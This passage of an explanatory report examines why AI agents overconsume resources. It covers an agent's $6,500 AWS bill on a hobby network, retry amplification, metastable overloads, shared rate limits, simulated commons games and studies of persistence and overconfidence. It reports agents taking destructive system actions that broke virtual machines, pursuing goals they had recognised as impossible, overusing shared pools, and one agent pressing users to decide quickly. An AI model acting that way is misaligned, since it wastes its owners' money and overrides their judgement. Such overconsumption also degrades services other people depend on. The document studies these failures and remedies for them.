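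The choice of five huge machines for a hobby network, which people laughed at, would probably have cost only $300 by itself. Repeating it raised the cost to $6,500. Machine size still mattered, because repetition multiplies the cost of each copy. If the agent had put a single $5-a-month server in its template, even a hundred copies would have cost less than $20 for the day.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Kelly points out that the original request is behind a sign-in and the email is missing from the public archive, so the story depends on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator chose to report. Lan Tian also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. The operator was asking strangers for money and so had a motive to name a large figure. One member suspected a scam from the first day. But someone inflating the loss would have had little reason to announce later that AWS had forgiven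 most of it. The reduced charge would still pay for a $5 server for more than 31 years.

### Why an agent may rent too much

Lan Tian could see the agent's messages but not its instructions or its workings, so the agent's reasons can only be inferred. In the request, "an index of the network" could mean a list of the few machines that answer or a record of every possible address, made once or renewed every hour. The agent chose the most demanding interpretation on both counts, which naturally led it to use large machines. Nobody who knew the network had reviewed that interpretation before the agent began to spend money.

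The agent may also have copied a set-up designed for businesses. Most published examples of cloud set-ups come from businesses, which have good reason to use spare capacity and load balancers, and a model that has learned from these examples might reproduce the whole arrangement for a hobby project. This would explain why the agent added fail-over capacity that the task did not reasonably require.

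A third possibility is that the agent didn't know how much waiting would cost and had no budget to compare the amount with. It did know that waiting cost money, because its messages mentioned the credits that the idle machines were using up. But it used this fact to press the members for a quick decision, when it could have switched the machines off and rented them again later.

An agent may also choose oversized machines because it cares more about avoiding failure than avoiding waste. Suppose it judges that a $5-a-month server has a 90 percent chance of being adequate and that the five large machines have a 99 percent chance. If its objective counts only success, it will choose the large machines whatever they cost. If money counts too, the large machines cost about $300 more for the day and add nine percentage points, so they are worth having only if the finished index is worth more than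 about $3,300, which is more than most hobbyists would pay. The better plan is to try the small server first and move to larger machines if it fails. This is easy in a cloud that rents by the hour, though less attractive under a deadline.

*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* goes much further, asserting that models choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal "every time" because training optimizes for it. One incident can't support that claim, and the post offers no experiment. An earlier case on DN42 gives a small reason for doubt. About two months before the incident, according to Lan Tian, another operator's agent asked to join, followed the procedure and submitted a correct registration request, but its network never appeared on DN42.

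## Retries and the exhaustion of shared services

The DN42 agent rented huge machines, but an agent can strain other people's systems without doing that. Ordinary requests can bring down an already overloaded service if every program that depends on it keeps retrying.

### How one request becomes 64

A retry repeats a failed request in the hope that it will succeed. Many programs retry automatically, which becomes dangerous when several layers of software all do it. Suppose an agent's tool calls a client library, the library sends the request to a gateway, and the gateway queries a database. If the database is down and each of the three makes up to four attempts, the tool calls the library four times, the library contacts the gateway 16 times, and the gateway queries the database 64 times. In general, *L* layers that each make up to *r* attempts can turn one request into

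*r*^*L*

requests. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calls this effect retry amplification and points out that the usual advice on retries assumes a single caller and a single service. Each layer's setting looks modest on its own. The settings are also easy to misread, because "two retries" means three attempts. Two layers with two retries each can therefore produce nine requests, as tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) works out.

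The multiplier stays hidden while the service is healthy. The stacked layers behave like one program that keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of attempts per request is

(1 − *p*^*N*)/(1 − *p*), where *N* = *r*^*L*

For three layers of four attempts, *N* is 64.

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts per request |
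|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries add the most load when the service can least handle it. In practice, failures tend to happen together, so the jump from about one attempt to 64 can be abrupt. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* examined 200 open-source Python projects and then simulated common retry policies. When many parts of a system failed at once, standard policies cut the success rate by a quarter.

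### The agent as another layer

After 64 failed queries, the tool returns an error. An ordinary program would usually stop there and report the problem to a person, but an agent will often call the tool again. If it calls the tool four times in all, the database receives 256 queries. The error message rarely mentions the repeated queries, so the model usually cannot tell that each failed call involved 64 of them.

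This layer is harder to control than the ones below it. An engineer can look up a library's number of attempts in its settings, but the agent's number depends on the model's output and has no maximum without a stopping bound. The agent may also reword the request or switch to another tool that uses the same database, and software that blocks repeated requests could miss these variations.

Stacked retries might explain the accounting agent's pace. If each decision set off 64 calls, the agent needed only about 234 decisions to make 15,000 calls in an hour, or one every 15 seconds, which a model can easily manage. Churchill doesn't describe the layers in that company's software, so this is only a possibility.

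### Backoff, random delay and retry budgets

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program roughly doubles its wait after each failure. Most versions add a random delay so that programs that failed together don't all return together. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, built a proxy, a program that sits between a group of agents and their model provider, and gave it this rule:

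wait before retry *k* = min(*M*, *b* · 2^*k* + *U*)

Here *b* is a base delay, *U* is a random number between 0 and *b*, and *M* is the longest wait allowed. If the provider specifies a wait time, the proxy uses that instead.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes what happens when agents skip these precautions and all retry after the same fixed interval. Its test script simulates 100 simultaneous switches to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute.

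As a rough illustration, suppose 100 agents send requests at the same moment to a provider that accepts the first 15 requests in each minute and refuses the rest. If every refused agent retries after one second, the last one gets through after six minutes, by which time the provider has refused 17,100 requests. If the agents instead wait 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, the provider refuses only 710. But the agents still retry together, so at most 15 get through each time and the rest then wait twice as long. The last agent gets through after 34 minutes, and for most of that time the provider receives no requests. Random delays would spread the requests across those idle minutes.

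The random part of HiveMind's rule never exceeds the base delay, so after a long wait it separates the agents by only a few seconds. Choosing the whole wait at random between zero and the doubled value would spread them much more widely.

Backoff spaces out attempts but doesn't limit how many there are. A retry budget limits them by capping retries as a share of new requests. If each of three layers may add at most 10 percent, the load on the database can rise by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 64. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* proposes a budget that adapts to conditions and responds to signals from overloaded services. In its simulations, adaptive policies kept the success rate at baseline.

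These controls usually sit in the software below the agent, which weakens them. When a tool reports failure after a series of increasing waits and the agent calls it again, the waits restart from the base delay. A budget in a proxy that handles all the agent's traffic would still work, because it counts every request, whether a library or a model sent it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a general class of such failures, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a sustaining effect, often retries, keeps it there after the trigger ends. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of such problems.

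For example, suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and handles them in order of arrival. Demand is normally 600 a second. Callers wait ten seconds for an answer and make up to three attempts. The service doesn't cancel a request when its caller stops waiting.

1. A surge raises demand to 1,500 requests a second for half a minute. The queue grows by 500 a second, and after 20 seconds it contains 10,000 requests, which is ten seconds of work.
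2. New requests now wait more than ten seconds. Their callers time out and send them again.
3. The surge ends and demand returns to 600. But each request now times out three times, so the service receives 1,800 a second and the queue grows by 800 a second.
4. The service keeps working at full capacity, mostly on answers that nobody is waiting for any more.

Nothing in this example is broken, and demand is well below capacity, yet the service won't recover by itself. It can recover only if demand falls below 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. Between 333 and 1,000, it runs normally until a surge overloads it. Engineers call this range the vulnerable state.

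If the callers are tools, and agents call each failed tool up to three times, each request can produce nine attempts. Demand must then fall below 111, rather than 333, for the service to recover. The extra retries add almost no load on an ordinary day, so the operators are unlikely to notice that a much smaller demand could now keep the service down.

Huang (2022) surveyed more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and the outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Engineers' mistakes triggered about 45 percent, and load spikes about 35 percent. The survey predates the widespread use of agents, so it shows that metastable failures cause real outages but not how often agents trigger them.

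Operators can end the overload by turning retries off, discarding the queue or temporarily refusing most requests. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two measures in use. Facebook's services switch to answering the newest requests first once a queue forms, because the callers who have waited longest may have given up. Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, stops accepting requests for a queue that is longer than a set limit while refusals persist.

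Canceling abandoned requests would also help in the example, but it's a weaker remedy for language models. The server must process the whole prompt before a model writes anything. In the overloaded runs in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, a retry could not reuse the server's processing from the earlier attempt. For an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens, that means repeating a lot of work. The paper tests an alternative in which the server connects the retry to the original request, if it is still running, and replays the output so far.

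Servers that run agents can get stuck in an overloaded state even without retries. Each server caches its processing of each agent's history. If a surge brings more sessions than the cache can hold, the server has to process some histories again from the start. Turns then take longer, so sessions stay open longer and more of them compete for the cache.

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) found that a temporary surge could leave such a server degraded at a load it had previously handled, and that the build-up of active sessions sustained the failure. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found much the same and reports that pausing existing work ended the failure far more reliably than turning away new work. It also cites an independent test in which a ten-minute surge cut useful output by about 88 percent. These are experiments on test systems. A runaway swarm of sub-agents could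 cause such a surge, but so could heavy ordinary use.

### One allowance for a whole organization

An agent can also block other users from a working service by using up a shared rate limit. Suppose an organization may send a provider two million input tokens a minute, and an agent sends its 100,000-token history to the model every ten seconds. If cached tokens count toward the limit, the agent uses 600,000 tokens a minute, so four such agents exceed the limit. If a customer-service chatbot on the same account needs 50,000 tokens a minute, the provider would then refuse nearly one in five of its requests, assuming refusals fall at random. With 156 such agents, the provider would refuse about 98 percent of them. The chatbot's owners may not know that the agents exist.

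An agent's retries can block its own work. tianpan.co (2026) describes a single user request that starts dozens of tool calls at once, all drawing on the same allowance. The provider refuses some of the calls, the agent retries them, and the retries use up the rest of the allowance. The session can end with none of the work finished.

Agyemang and colleagues report a milder case. On April 15, 2026, they started 11 Claude Code agents that shared one API key and one network proxy. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, while eight finished. The researchers say all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart, but they don't report trying this. Two of the failures were dropped connections and the third was a gateway error, so the bottleneck may have been the shared proxy or the network rather than the rate limit.

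In a further test, simulated agents called a mock provider that accepted 50 requests a minute. Without coordination, all the agents finished when there were five, but none finished when there were ten. With the HiveMind proxy, nine out of ten finished, as did all 50 in a larger test. The difference would be smaller in practice, because the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, and many real agents would have retried.

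The researchers expected that limiting the number of simultaneous requests would be enough, but in a simulation of the 11-agent incident, nine agents still failed with that limit alone. Retries by the proxy made the most difference. Retries can therefore prevent failures in a group of agents, although they can also overwhelm a service. It helps to have a single program that monitors all the traffic and schedules each retry.

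User reports of this failure are scarce. Khan's second set of 20 projects produced one, issue 1276 in the VoltAgent framework, which Khan labels rate-limit amplification. None of the eight clusters in the main catalog has that label. One case is too few to estimate how often the failure occurs. Khan was also looking for budget overruns, so the search may have missed colleagues whose requests failed but who had no bill to report.

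Even a single model often divides a budget badly among its own tasks. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models several problems and one budget for all of them. When the budget was tight, models most often failed by spending it on some problems and missing others they should have attempted. They had solved the missed problems when given them separately, so the failure was in how they divided the budget.

### Experiments on shared pools

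*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a pool of API credits as a commons, a shared resource that people can ruin even when each of them acts sensibly. If agents share a daily allowance, each one advances its own task by using the API freely and has no reason to hold back. Researchers have tested how language models behave in such situations, mostly with simulated fisheries.

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or ten tons each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses. Two other scenarios,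 a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could share a resource without exhausting it, using 15 models that are all now obsolete. A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3 percent of runs, compared with 46.7 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Most models never survived, and several emptied the resource in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. Adding a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents lowered survival to 33.3 percent.

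*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) repeated the fishery game with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though none of the strongest now available. It also made the game harsher. Each agent needs seven tons a round and is out for good if its catch and savings fall short. In two versions, the lake's capacity shrinks during the game. The table gives the results for groups that could talk but not make binding rules.

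| Lake's final capacity | Final sustainable catch | Catch five agents need | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| 65 tons | 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| 56 tons | 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

Even with plenty of fish, the models differed greatly. GPT-5.4 Mini kept everyone alive in all five of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 depleted the lake every time, after 2.6 rounds on average. When agents could write and vote on binding rules, Haiku kept everyone alive in four of five runs. Across all eight models, the rules raised the share of runs in which everyone survived from 52.5 to 75 percent when fish were plentiful, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. The rules made little difference when fish were scarce.

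Groups of agents now fail differently than they did in 2024. In the original experiment, a single agent often took more than the whole group could safely catch. Rehm found that this almost never happened with the newer models, but the group's total was still too high in about a fifth of rounds with a full lake and in more than half when the lake shrank. A limit that only stopped single agents from taking that much would have missed nearly all of this overfishing.

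Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar dependence on scarcity with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve that refilled over time. The researchers told each copy to keep its own electricity running, and the copies couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when its maximum refill rate could meet their needs. When they needed 20 percent more than that rate, they requested an average of 1.21 times the rate over the first 12 rounds and ran the reserve down.

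The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to their own later needs. This differs from the classic tragedy of the commons, in which ruining the resource is rational for each user. The models acted as if they gave too little weight to future needs. They also had no instruction to protect the reserve, and most agents that share an API today probably don't have one either.

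Users who imitate one another could make the problem worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) open *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with a rate-limited API as an example of a shared resource, though they tested simpler games. They had three models write strategies for these games as computer programs, with instructions either to be selfish or to help the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

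These results apply only partly to APIs. A lake that agents overfish this month has fewer fish next month, but a rate limit resets every minute no matter how much anyone used before. A service in a metastable failure is more like the lake, because past overuse reduces the useful work it can do now. The agents in these games also know that the resource is limited, and most know that others depend on it, whereas an agent stuck retrying a broken tool may have no information about anyone else. The experiments are therefore a better model of many agents working normally than of a single runaway agent.

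### Load on public services

The clearest sign of agents straining a public service comes from GitHub, which stores much of the world's software. GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided it needed a thirtyfold increase, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Neowin attributes the growth to AI-assisted programming and says it severely strained the site's reliability. The problems continued into the autumn. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) counted eight incidents in October that degraded GitHub's services. The count doesn't show how many of these incidents agents caused, since software defects and equipment failures also take sites down.

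Most of the growth in GitHub's load probably comes from work that people wanted. A company that uses agents to write ten times as much code will store ten times as much code, even if every agent works correctly. An unknown share of the load comes from agents that resubmit the same failing change all night, but GitHub's capacity figures don't separate it from the wanted work.

Crawlers, programs that companies run to copy large parts of the web, often for training data, are a separate source of load. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which crawlers run by companies competing for training data took down some small code-hosting sites with traffic that resembled an attack. The companies didn't intend the outages, but they had chosen to collect data on that scale. The outages didn't come from an agent running away within a task, and a stopping bound on agents would not have prevented them.

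When a site goes down, its staff will find it hard to tell a runaway agent from legitimate heavy use. Server logs record addresses, accounts, times and the pages or files requested, but not what the task was or how much traffic it warranted. In a package registry's logs, a coding agent that reinstalls its packages after every failed test looks much like a company's automated build system, which may also download the same files hundreds of times a day. Identical requests that repeat and then stop abruptly, as they would when someone ends a run, would suggest a runaway agent. Confirming this would require the agent's own logs, which its operator holds and has little reason to share.

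## Why agents do not economise

Without limits, nothing interrupts a runaway agent, but this does not explain why the agent keeps going. The model could end a hopeless run at any point by returning a final answer. Boredom alone would usually make a person give up after watching the same tool fail forty times.

### When another step is worth its cost

Metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, offers a rule for when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set it out in 1991, defining the value of a computation as the improvement expected from it minus its cost. Callaway, Gul and colleagues restate the rule in *Learning to select computations* (2017), where an agent should keep computing while some computation has positive value, then act on the best option so far. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models.

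For an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task, let *V* be the value of success, *c* the cost of the next attempt, and *p* the chance that this attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. An agent that looks one attempt ahead should continue while

*p* · *V* > *c*

Suppose success is worth $100 and each attempt costs $4. The first attempt has a 0.4 chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 0.2 chance, and the chance keeps halving with each attempt as the agent runs through its better ideas.

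| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier ones failed | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | $40 | $36 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $20 | $16 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $10 | $6 |
| 4 | 0.05 | $5 | $1 |
| 5 | 0.025 | $2.50 | −$1.50 |

An agent that weighs the price stops after the fourth attempt. It succeeds about 59 percent of the time and never spends more than $16. An agent that sees no price keeps trying until it succeeds, because another attempt always has some chance of success and appears to cost nothing. This raises its overall chance of success only to about 61 percent. In the other 39 percent of cases it never stops, and by the 26th attempt it has spent more than success would have been worth.

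The rule ignores money already spent, because stopping won't recover it. It does depend on the price of the next attempt, which rises for a language model as its history grows. If the first attempt cost $4 and each later one cost $1 more than the last, the fourth would cost $7 for an expected gain of $5, so the agent should stop after three.

Looking one step ahead works when each step helps less than the one before, but it can stop an agent too early when steps help only in combination. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not give the manager enough confidence to leave a city unevacuated, but two or more might. Similarly, a coding agent that sets up a test environment has fixed nothing yet, but its next repairs are more likely to work. A better rule estimates the value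 of the whole sequence of steps, which is much harder to calculate.

The calculation itself also takes time. Russell and Subramanian pointed out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. So no practical agent can follow the rule exactly, though an approximation may be good enough. In a simple test of when to stop gathering evidence, a policy learned with Callaway and colleagues' method scored within 5.19 percent of the optimum.

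The original theory dealt with thinking, which has no direct effect on anyone else. A tool call can slow a service for other users, so *c* should include that harm as well as the fee.

An agent might break the rule for four reasons, all of which can occur in a single run. Its objective may leave out resource use, it may be unable to see how much it has used, it may misjudge its progress, or its training may have made it persist.

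### Objectives that leave out cost

People usually tell an agent what to produce but not how much the result is worth. The DN42 agent, for example, seems to have had no such figure. A human contractor would probably have asked, or guessed that an index of a hobby network was worth a few dollars.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) observes that existing agent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mainly measure whether the agent completes the task and usually report resource use only afterwards. If two models succeed equally often, a developer who ranks them by completion alone has no reason to prefer the one that uses fewer resources. EcoAgent-Bench sets a budget and prices for actions in each task, so the best choice of tool depends on the money available and on what the agent has already learned.

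Vague instructions can also increase the bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks with different descriptions. Replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the problem raised token use by 29.7 percent, with an increase on every task measured. This increase is small compared with a runaway bill, but a user who saw only the total might blame the agent for tokens that the request added.

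One possible remedy is to add cost to the objective, but the agent then has to balance two quantities for the whole run. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can maintain such a balance. They ran two small models through simple text simulations, with ten 100-step trials for each type of task. In one type, the model had to hold two measures near their targets while random changes pushed them away, and too much was as bad as too little. In another, it divided a limited harvest between two goods, each of which added less reward the more of it the model took. The model saw its rewards after every step.

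Both models could usually hold one measure near a target. With two measures, they often did well at first, then drove one far past its target, sometimes neglecting the other. One model increased the amount it took at each step. In the harvest task, both models often maximized one good and ignored the other. A hint about balancing the two goods helped greatly, but some runs still went wrong after a good start.

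The context window was nowhere near full when these failures began, so the models had not run out of room for their instructions. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the results, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions. If so, a history full of retries would make another retry more likely, which would help explain runaway loops. They also suggest that models under strain fall back on unlimited maximisation because of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. They did not test either explanation.

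The experiments show that a model can understand a limit, follow it for dozens of steps and then stop. An agent told to keep costs down might drift in the same way. But the simulations didn't charge the models for tokens or tool calls, and results from two small models from 2025 are weak evidence about the much stronger ones in use now.

### Agents that cannot see their spending

An agent whose objective penalises spending still needs a way to track it. The basic loop gives the model no running total of tokens or money unless the harness adds one.

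In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested what happens when an agent is told how much of its budget is left. Their agents answered difficult research questions with two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading a page, and could call each tool only a limited number of times. In some runs, a "Budget Tracker" gave the agent advice at the start on how to adapt to its budget, then showed the number of calls used and left after every tool result. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

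| Tracker | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the agent with the tracker and a limit of ten calls did as well as the agent with no tracker and a limit of a hundred, and cost 31.3 percent less. But this comparison changes both the tracker and the call limit. When the limit was ten calls in both cases, the tracker raised spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, and the agent got more questions right. Each correct answer cost about 50 cents without the tracker and 53 cents with it, so the tracker did not make the agent more economical.

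The agents without a tracker used on average only about 14 of the hundred searches they were allowed, and often stopped because they judged that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck. An agent that can't see its budget may therefore use too few resources as easily as too many.

A visible budget also restrains an agent less than a price on what it uses. The tracker's instructions were to "make the best use of the available resources", and the experiment gave credit for correct answers but none for unused calls. In the earlier example, an agent with $40 to spend and no reason to save any of it would make up to ten attempts, six more than the rule allows. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found this pattern in agents that gather evidence with tools. When told that their steps were limited, the agents tended to stop at the limit, whatever the evidence showed.

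An agent could economise more easily if it could forecast its token use. Bai and colleagues asked each of their eight models to do this for the 500 software problems on which they had measured actual use. Each model could look through the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate of tokens instead of a repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, which accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation. All the models also tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens.

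Two older Claude models used over twice as many tokens on these estimates as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2's estimates were moderately accurate and used less than 6 percent as many tokens as the task. Human experts' estimates of how long a task would take a developer were little help in predicting token use. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task they rated at over an hour.

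Forecasting the total cost of a task is harder than applying the stopping rule, which needs only the remaining cost. *TokenCast* (2026) includes forecasts of the remaining cost, which it updates as the agent finishes calls and its context grows. The harness can also measure the length of the history, so it could give the model a rough estimate of the next round's cost. The number of rounds still needed is much less certain and depends on how well the agent judges its progress.

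### Misjudged progress

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents on average overestimated their scores, and that giving them more reasoning made almost no difference.

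Overconfidence of this size need not cause a runaway, and it is much less dangerous to a budget than a failure to learn from failed attempts. Suppose the agent in the $100 example multiplies each small chance of success by 3.5, the ratio of 77 to 22. It values the fifth attempt at $8.75 and the sixth at $4.38, so it stops after the fifth, having made only two attempts too many. But if it goes on believing that every new attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, however many have failed, it will never stop.

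Impossible tasks are the most direct test of whether agents economise, since the right number of attempts is close to zero. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports 360 trials on planning problems that had no solution. The systems recognised this in 32 trials, or 8.9 percent. They wrongly claimed that a solvable problem had no solution only once in 1,440 trials. Because the errors are so lopsided, a designer could make agents much quicker to give up before the lost successes began to matter.

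*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that on infeasible tasks, agents that carried on until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens, depending on the model, as when they stopped early. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect on 100 software problems that none of their models solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more on these than on problems that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million more.

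A model's internal activity may contain better information about whether it will succeed than its actions suggest. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple statistical detectors on the internal activity of language models during tasks. The detectors could predict failure from the first round, well before methods based only on what the agent did. The researchers used them to stop runs they expected to fail, and could set the minimum share of successful runs to preserve.

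*BAGEN* (2026) did something similar without looking inside the model. At each turn, it asked the agent whether it could still finish the task within its budget, and ended the run if the agent said this was impossible. This saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The agents already had enough information to stop sooner and only needed a rule for acting on it.

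Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the cost of a run and the value of a success. Suppose that half of 100 runs would fail, and that early stopping saves half the cost of those runs but loses three successes worth $100 each. Early stopping is then worthwhile only if a failed run would otherwise cost more than $12. For a cheap job with a valuable result, it would be better to let the agent carry on.

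### Training that rewards persistence

Training can make an agent persist even when it has good reason to stop. Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, however long the run takes. Giving up earns 0, while another attempt with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success earns slightly more on average, so training favours models that keep trying. This reward leaves out cost, as an instruction might, but the omission has shaped the model's habits, so a user may not be able to correct it by stating a price in the prompt.

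OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work for very long periods. It often kept trying when it met an obstacle in its environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI presents this persistence as both the source of the model's usefulness and a source of risk. The post supports a link between training and persistence, but it doesn't give the reward used in training or measure how many tokens the model wasted.

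*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* comes closer to testing whether better instructions would break the habit. Its agents would rate the evidence they had found as useless and then send another query. Telling the agents that they could answer without evidence made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Telling them the cost of a call or the stopping rule was not enough either. The researchers also tested whether the agents had simply lost count of their useless results, but the agents still did not use the count to decide when to stop.

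These results count against the idea that agents use too many resources only because they lack information. However, several of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may follow a stated rule more faithfully. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agents persisted out of habit or had difficulty following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem and tended to stop after one useless result.

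*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence, from agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. It tested nine models for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Of the 90 tasks written to elicit this tendency, thirty had harmful details in the surrounding files or messages, thirty were ambiguous, and thirty were contradictory or impossible. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human raters on 93.75 percent of labels in a sample of 48.

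The agents showed the tendency in 80.8 percent of tasks on average, and in 87.4 percent of those with contradictory or impossible goals. Agents asked to find a video uploaded to YouTube 46 years ago, long before the site existed, scrolled endlessly. When asked to set aside 20,000 gigabytes on a disk that was far too small, agents first tried the graphical settings and then powerful system commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. Others noticed partway through a task that an image could not have negative dimensions, but sometimes tried another method anyway.

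In that last case the agent had recognized the problem, so misjudgment alone cannot explain what it did next. Shayegani and colleagues describe agents that focus on how to do a task before considering whether to do it, and agents whose actions do not match their own reasoning. Prompting the agents to consider feasibility and safety, or to pause and reflect, reduced the behavior, but much of it remained.

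The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behavior, so the 80.8 percent does not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. All nine models are also well behind those now in use. Every run ended after at most 15 steps, so the study shows how agents begin to pursue a hopeless goal but not how many resources they would use on it.

### Expensive runs that are worth it

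A persistent agent also gets results that an agent with a tight budget would miss. The model in OpenAI's account disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Halfway through, an observer might have seen only a large bill and no proof. In Liu and colleagues' more modest experiment, raising the limit from ten calls to a hundred increased the share of correct answers from 10.3 to 12.6 percent, though it nearly doubled the cost.

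The stopping rule allows for this, since a more valuable result justifies more attempts. If success in the earlier example were worth $10,000 instead of $100, the agent should make up to ten attempts instead of four. The limit rises so little because the chance of success halves with each attempt. On a problem where the hundredth idea is about as promising as the first, a long run could be sensible throughout.

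A failed run doesn't prove waste either. In 41 percent of cases, the agent that followed the rule perfectly in that example still spent $16 and got nothing. Whether its spending was wasteful depends on what it could have known before each attempt, which the final bill doesn't show.

The log of the run is more useful. An agent that repeats an action when nothing relevant has changed has little reason to expect a different result. *BixBench3* (2026) used a language model to label failures in long computational biology tasks. Repetitive retry loops were 2.2 times as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts, and none appeared in the 65 highest-scoring ones. Giving up too early was also about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts, so making agents quit sooner to prevent loops could replace one failure with the other. Hard tasks may also cause both loops and low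 scores, in which case the loops are partly a symptom of task difficulty.

A log can also show that the agent continued a line of work after concluding that it was useless. This is stronger evidence of a fault than length or cost, because the reader does not have to guess what the agent should have known.

The most direct way to test whether extra spending helps is to run the same task on a smaller budget. If the success rate barely falls, the extra spending achieved little. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* made a similar comparison between methods and found that Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt without a gain that justified the cost. But results vary so much between runs that *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* recommends about five runs of each configuration for a reliable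 comparison on long, specialized tasks. Comparing two budgets would then take ten runs, which few owners will pay for when a single run has cost too much.

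## How to tell overconsumption from hoarding

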